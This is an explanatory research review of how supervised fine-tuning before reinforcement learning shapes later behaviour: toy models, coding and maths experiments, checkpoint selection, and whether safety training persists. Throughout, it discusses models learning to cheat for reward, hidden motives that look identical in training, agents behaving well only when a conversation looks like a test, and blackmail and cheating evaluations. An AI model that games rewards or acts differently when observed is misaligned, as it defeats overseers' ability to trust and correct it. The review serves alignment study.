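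Cheating takes longer to spread when the model starts with less of it. If only honest work and cheating remain, the exact gradient takes about nine times as long to raise cheating to 50% from 0.1% as from 1%. A developer might finish training before that happens, but the toy model always reaches the higher reward eventually. Sampling makes the delay less reliable. Geodesic found that, from some starting points, the model stayed honest under the exact gradient but learned to cheat in some sampled runs, because it happened to cheat early and the reward reinforced it.

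The toy model leaves out a KL penalty, which can permanently limit cheating if the reference model rarely cheats. With β = 0.1, the extra reward of 0.2 multiplies the odds of cheating by e², or about 7.4, relative to the reference model. If the reference model never fails and cheats 1% of the time, the optimal policy cheats about 7% of the time, however long training lasts. If the reference model cheats 0.1% of the time, the optimal policy cheats about 0.7% of the time. Without the penalty, a good starting checkpoint only postpones cheating. Several of the experiments below used no KL penalty, so they lacked this limit.

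Geodesic presents this as intuition, not proof. The toy model has one task, and changing one θ affects the other actions' probabilities only because all the probabilities must sum to one. In a language model, training on one reply changes parameters that also affect all other replies, including those to unrelated prompts.

### The same behaviour for different reasons

In the last version of the toy model, the policy chooses among three motives instead of actions. One motive fails at the task. The other two succeed equally often in training, but only one of them leads to good behaviour elsewhere. Because the reward depends only on success, both successful motives earn the same reward on average, and whichever starts out more common grows faster. Geodesic compared three starting points and found identical training curves, but only the run that began with more of the good motive behaved well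 outside training.

In practice, a bad motive might not keep earning as much reward as an honest one. Geodesic suggests that a model with hidden aims would sometimes act on them during training and so earn slightly less. The honest motive could then come to dominate even if it was much weaker at the start.

Barzdukas and colleagues built language models that resemble this version of the toy model. In their experiment with the characters Alice and Bob, described earlier, SFT made the two about equally common, and reinforcement learning then selected the one that received more reward. In a preliminary check that sampled answers with normal randomness, accuracy on the rewarded questions doubled from 30% to 60%, as one would expect if training only changed which character answered. The result held for other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and when the two sets of questions came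 from different reading and science tests.

In a larger version, each question had one of six labels, A to F, and SFT taught the model twenty policies, one for every possible choice of three labels. Each policy answered questions with its three labels and refused the rest. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, D and F. After this training, the model almost always used the one policy that answered all three. Accuracy rose to about 60% on those labels and fell to zero on B, C and E.

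Another version of the experiment used questions labelled with years. Each of three policies answered questions up to a cutoff year, 2024, 2025 or 2026, and refused later ones. The SFT data was 80% from the 2024 policy, 15% from the 2025 policy and 5% from the 2026 policy, and after SFT the model used the 2024 policy 78% of the time. Reinforcement learning on questions from 2025 then raised the model's use of the 2025 policy to 81%. Training on questions from 2026 raised its use of the 2026 policy to 96%. The model got every question from 2027 wrong at every stage, because none of the three policies answered them.

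The first of these two steps also tests what happens when two policies earn the same reward, since both the 2025 and the 2026 policies answer questions from 2025. The 2025 policy was three times as common in the SFT data, so it would have reached 75% if reinforcement learning had only removed the 2024 policy and kept that ratio. It reached 81%, which fits the prediction that an early lead grows, but the difference is small. The second step shows that reinforcement learning can overcome an early lead, since a policy that made up only 5% of the SFT data won once it was the only one earning the reward.

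Barzdukas and colleagues taught all these models their bad policies on purpose, and a filter for good dialogue should remove most examples of that kind. The experiments are still relevant to rated dialogue, because a rating measures how good a reply was in one situation, not what the same policy would do in another. If an agent in the training data behaves well only when a conversation looks like a test, its replies to test-like conversations will pass the filter.

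### Too much supervised training

Research on programming shows that SFT can go too far in making good replies likely before reinforcement learning starts, although the toy model suggests making them as likely as possible. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two pretrained models on 5,000 programming problems with solutions written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. They saved checkpoints after different numbers of passes over the data and trained each one with the same 400 steps of GRPO, with no KL penalty. The reward depended only on whether a program passed all its tests.

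The table shows the share of single attempts that succeeded before reinforcement learning and the best *pass@10* during reinforcement learning. Pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The figures are averages of three runs.

| Passes of SFT | Qwen, 3B: single attempts before | Best pass@10 during RL | DeepSeek, 6.7B: single attempts before | Best pass@10 during RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
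| 1.0 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 35.1% | 86.1% |
| 1.9 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 38.3% | 89.1% |
| 2.9 | 15.9% | 67.1% | not trained | not trained |
| 3.8 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 41.3% | 88.1% |
| 5.8 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 41.3% | 88.8% |

The Qwen checkpoint with the highest score before reinforcement learning was the worst starting point for it. For DeepSeek, the choice of checkpoint made little difference.

Aphale and Liu attribute the contrast to a loss of variety. GRPO judges each attempt against the others in its group, so if all the attempts at a problem succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. With g attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of this is

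$$P(\text{no signal}) = p^g + (1-p)^g.$$

For groups of eight, more than half give no signal once p falls below 8.3%. The most heavily trained Qwen checkpoint started above this level, at 18.7%, where about 19% of groups would give no signal. But its success rate fell to 2% by step 200, and at that rate 85% of groups give none. DeepSeek's checkpoints all started at least four times above the threshold. (The calculation treats every problem as equally hard. In practice, some are much harder than others, which raises the share of wasted groups.)

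More SFT also made the Qwen model's next-token predictions more certain. Their average entropy fell from 0.227 after one pass over the training data to 0.120 after 5.8 passes, and during reinforcement learning it fell furthest in the model that had received the most SFT. When entropy is low, the eight attempts resemble each other, so they tend to fail together.

Two attempts to fix the problem failed. The first, a small KL penalty, reduced the best pass@10 from 82.4% to 68.4% for the lightly trained checkpoint and from 52.7% to 46.1% for the heavily trained one, in a single run of each. The second was *label smoothing*, which makes SFT leave a little probability for every possible token. The resulting model solved 60% of problems on single attempts, by far the best score before reinforcement learning, but its pass@10 never exceeded 21.4% during reinforcement learning. Evidently the model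 needs variety among plausible solutions rather than among random tokens.

The damage from long SFT looks smaller in a more thorough evaluation, for which Aphale and Liu sampled 128 programs per problem before and after reinforcement learning. The Qwen model's pass@10 after reinforcement learning was 59.7% when it started from one pass of SFT, 64.3% from 1.9 passes and 55.3% from 5.8. The longest SFT still gave the worst result, but it was 9 points below the best rather than over 30. Pass@10 also fell during reinforcement learning for every Qwen checkpoint.

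### Hard problems

Reinforcement learning has the opposite problem when the starting model is too weak, because problems the model never solves provide no signal. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model produced no correct solution to more than half of a standard set of mathematics problems, even with 32 attempts at each. SFT on correct solutions seems like the obvious remedy.

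Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human-written solutions did not work as a starting point for reinforcement learning in the researchers' tests, which used problems the model had failed in all 128 attempts. Several passes of SFT made the model memorise the solutions, which left too little variety in its outputs for reinforcement learning. When the researchers stopped SFT early, the model could not reliably write in either its own style or that of the solutions.

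Qu and colleagues also took a short opening from each human solution, let the model finish it, and used the successful results for SFT, which is closer to selecting a model's own good replies. The model trained this way solved 5.1% of the hard problems on a single attempt, compared with 13.6% after reinforcement learning without the extra SFT. They don't make clear whether the 5.1% includes later reinforcement learning. In a separate test, entropy again collapsed during reinforcement learning from this checkpoint, and almost no more of the hard problems became solvable than with reinforcement learning without the extra SFT.

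Keeping the human openings in the prompt during reinforcement learning, and never training the model to write them, worked better. Half of the training prompts included an opening. The model learned to finish the solutions and then to solve the original problems unaided, getting 15.5% correct on a single attempt and 42.5% within 16. For dialogue, a developer could similarly add advice on a difficult conversation to some of the prompts during reinforcement learning and leave it out of others, though these studies didn't test this.

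### Choosing a checkpoint

Most developers choose an SFT checkpoint by its test score. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) examined how well that score predicts performance after reinforcement learning. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using SFT and then GRPO, and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. In one set of runs with Llama 3 8B, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the final score.

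Whether SFT helped depended on the model. For Mistral NeMo 12B, more SFT examples raised the score both before and after reinforcement learning. Repeating the same examples kept raising its score before reinforcement learning for four passes, but its final score stopped improving after two. For Qwen3 4B, repeated SFT greatly raised the score before reinforcement learning but lowered the final score. In some cases, reinforcement learning on the base model worked substantially better without SFT.

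SFT on the shortest solutions improved scores quickly, probably because those solutions were close to what the model already wrote, but models trained on solutions of mixed length usually performed better after reinforcement learning. For the same amount of SFT compute, two passes over half the examples usually beat one pass over all of them. Together with the results for Mistral and the programming models, this suggests stopping after about two passes, at least for data of this kind.

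Kang and colleagues found that pass@64, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, predicted the final score better than the ordinary SFT score did. When they varied the amount of data and the number of passes over it, pass@64 had a rank correlation with the final score of 0.95 for Llama and 0.92 for Mistral, compared with 0.75 and 0.78 for the SFT score. When they varied the dataset, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.98, compared with 0.69 and 0.70. Pass@64 measures how many problems reinforcement learning has some chance of learning from, but not how often the model solves them. Aphale and Liu's Qwen checkpoints all had a pass@64 between 89.7% and 93.2%, but they responded very differently to reinforcement learning.

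Loss on held-out examples also worked well for checkpoints trained on the same dataset. A rising loss was a sign that the model had overfitted and would gain less from reinforcement learning. In *Select Before Use*, however, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the checkpoint with the lowest loss was often a poor choice for preference training, where the SFT model is both the starting point and the reference. Their explanation is that SFT teaches a model to imitate replies, while preference training needs a model that can tell better replies from worse ones. They propose a measure of how well a checkpoint already matches the preferences, which requires no extra training. Using it to choose checkpoints raised the length-corrected win rate by up to 67.6% relative to other selection methods.

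The study by Li, Wu and colleagues is the closest of these to rated dialogue, because it concerns preferences rather than answers a program can check. A similar test for an agent like Sparrow would measure whether the checkpoint gives good replies higher probabilities than bad replies to the same dialogue. SFT on winning replies doesn't directly train the model to make this distinction.

### Whether safe behaviour lasts

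None of the experiments on mathematics and programming measured whether an assistant that behaves well after SFT still does so after reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues tested this for the methods in *Teaching Claude Why*. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model:

- One went through SFT on general chats and agent tasks, with only a little safety data.
- One first trained on documents about Claude's constitution and then had the same SFT.
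- One trained on the documents and then had SFT on high-quality dialogues about avoiding harm.
- One trained on the documents and then had SFT on questions about the model's own values and beliefs.

All four versions then went through reinforcement learning in settings that rewarded harmless behaviour. The researchers measured misconduct in the honeypots, knowledge of the constitution, and results on a broader automated check. They report that the benefits of the documents and the good dialogues lasted through reinforcement learning, and that better starting models led to better final models. Alignment also improved in the first version, so this reinforcement learning did not cause the bad behaviour.

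This was a fairly easy test of persistence, because the reward favoured the same kind of behaviour the earlier training taught. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its reward encouraged cheating. Every version trained on the special dialogues was also trained on the documents, so the test doesn't show how well the effects of the dialogues alone would have lasted.

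OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (Korbak, Raymond and colleagues, March 2026) describes a harder test. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. One version trained on 230,000 synthetic documents, about 340 million tokens, in which fictional AIs choose the right action, another trained on the same number of documents in which the AIs choose the wrong action, and the third skipped this stage. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

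As expected, on multiple-choice questions close to the documents' subject, the model trained on documents about good AIs chose the right action most often, and the one trained on documents about bad AIs chose it least often. The differences were smaller than in earlier work by Tice and colleagues, who created the documents.

In ordinary chats, the good and bad documents had similar effects on most tests, and both versions did at least as well as the one trained on neither. The two exceptions were that the good documents worked better against blackmail and the bad ones gave better results on a test of concern for human well-being. In tests of agents, including some that tempted the model to cheat on impossible programming tasks, the three versions scored about the same on average. OpenAI's researchers suggest that any text about AI misconduct, good or bad, may make the subject more prominent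 to the model and help it learn good behaviour later.

The study is better evidence that training on fictional documents generalises poorly than that reinforcement learning removes good habits. The documents' effect on chats and agents may never have been strong, and the gap on the multiple-choice questions remained after reinforcement learning. The study also used documents rather than dialogues, and the researchers say that other data, or more of it, might work better.

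Alignment scores rose during reinforcement learning on every chat test except blackmail, even though the reward did not involve safety. Google DeepMind's earlier comparison, in which Gemini behaved almost the same with and without its later training, also suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning leaves much of a model's safety behaviour intact. Neither result addresses the case Geodesic worries about, where the unwanted behaviour earns a higher reward.

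### When rated dialogue makes a good start

Fine-tuning a model on its own highly rated replies before reinforcement learning should disturb its range of answers less than fine-tuning it on a teacher's replies. Developers can easily lose this advantage by making too many passes over the data or by always keeping only the most conventional reply. They can check for this by sampling eight or more replies to each of several hundred new prompts. If the replies to each prompt are nearly identical, an earlier checkpoint is probably a better starting point, even if its average rating is slightly lower.

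The threshold from the programming experiments doesn't apply directly to dialogue, because a reward model gives graded scores and eight replies rarely get the same one. But if the replies are nearly the same, the differences between their scores may be mostly noise, and reinforcement learning will train the model on that noise.

When SFT has already made rule violations rare, reinforcement learning starts from a safer model but needs many more samples for each further improvement. If a model breaks a rule in 24% of its replies to some set of prompts, about 89% of groups of eight replies contain both good and bad ones, and reinforcement learning can learn from the contrast. If SFT has cut the rate to 1%, only about 8% of groups contain a violation. The remedy is to concentrate on the prompts that still lead to violations, as Glaese and colleagues did when they added red-team dialogues to Sparrow's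 reinforcement learning.

The fine-tuned model also has to behave well in the situations it will meet during reinforcement learning. GPT-5.2 made riskier tool choices after errors, and an agent in training meets errors constantly. The rated dialogues should therefore include some in which something has already gone wrong, such as a failed search or a user rejecting a correct answer.

The reward then has to be at least neutral towards that behaviour. If honest and dishonest replies receive the same reward, starting with a model that mostly replies honestly should favour honesty. If dishonest replies receive more, even an excellent SFT model only delays dishonesty, unless a KL penalty keeps the policy close to that model. The evidence on that penalty is mixed, since it lowered performance in the programming experiment, which didn't measure safety. Some loss of performance may be acceptable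 for a rule-following assistant.

Kang and colleagues suggest running reinforcement learning on a few SFT checkpoints first and using the results to predict how the others would perform. For dialogue, such a trial should include the pretrained model as a starting point and measure rule violations under probing as well as helpfulness. It would then provide the comparison missing from Sparrow's main experiments.
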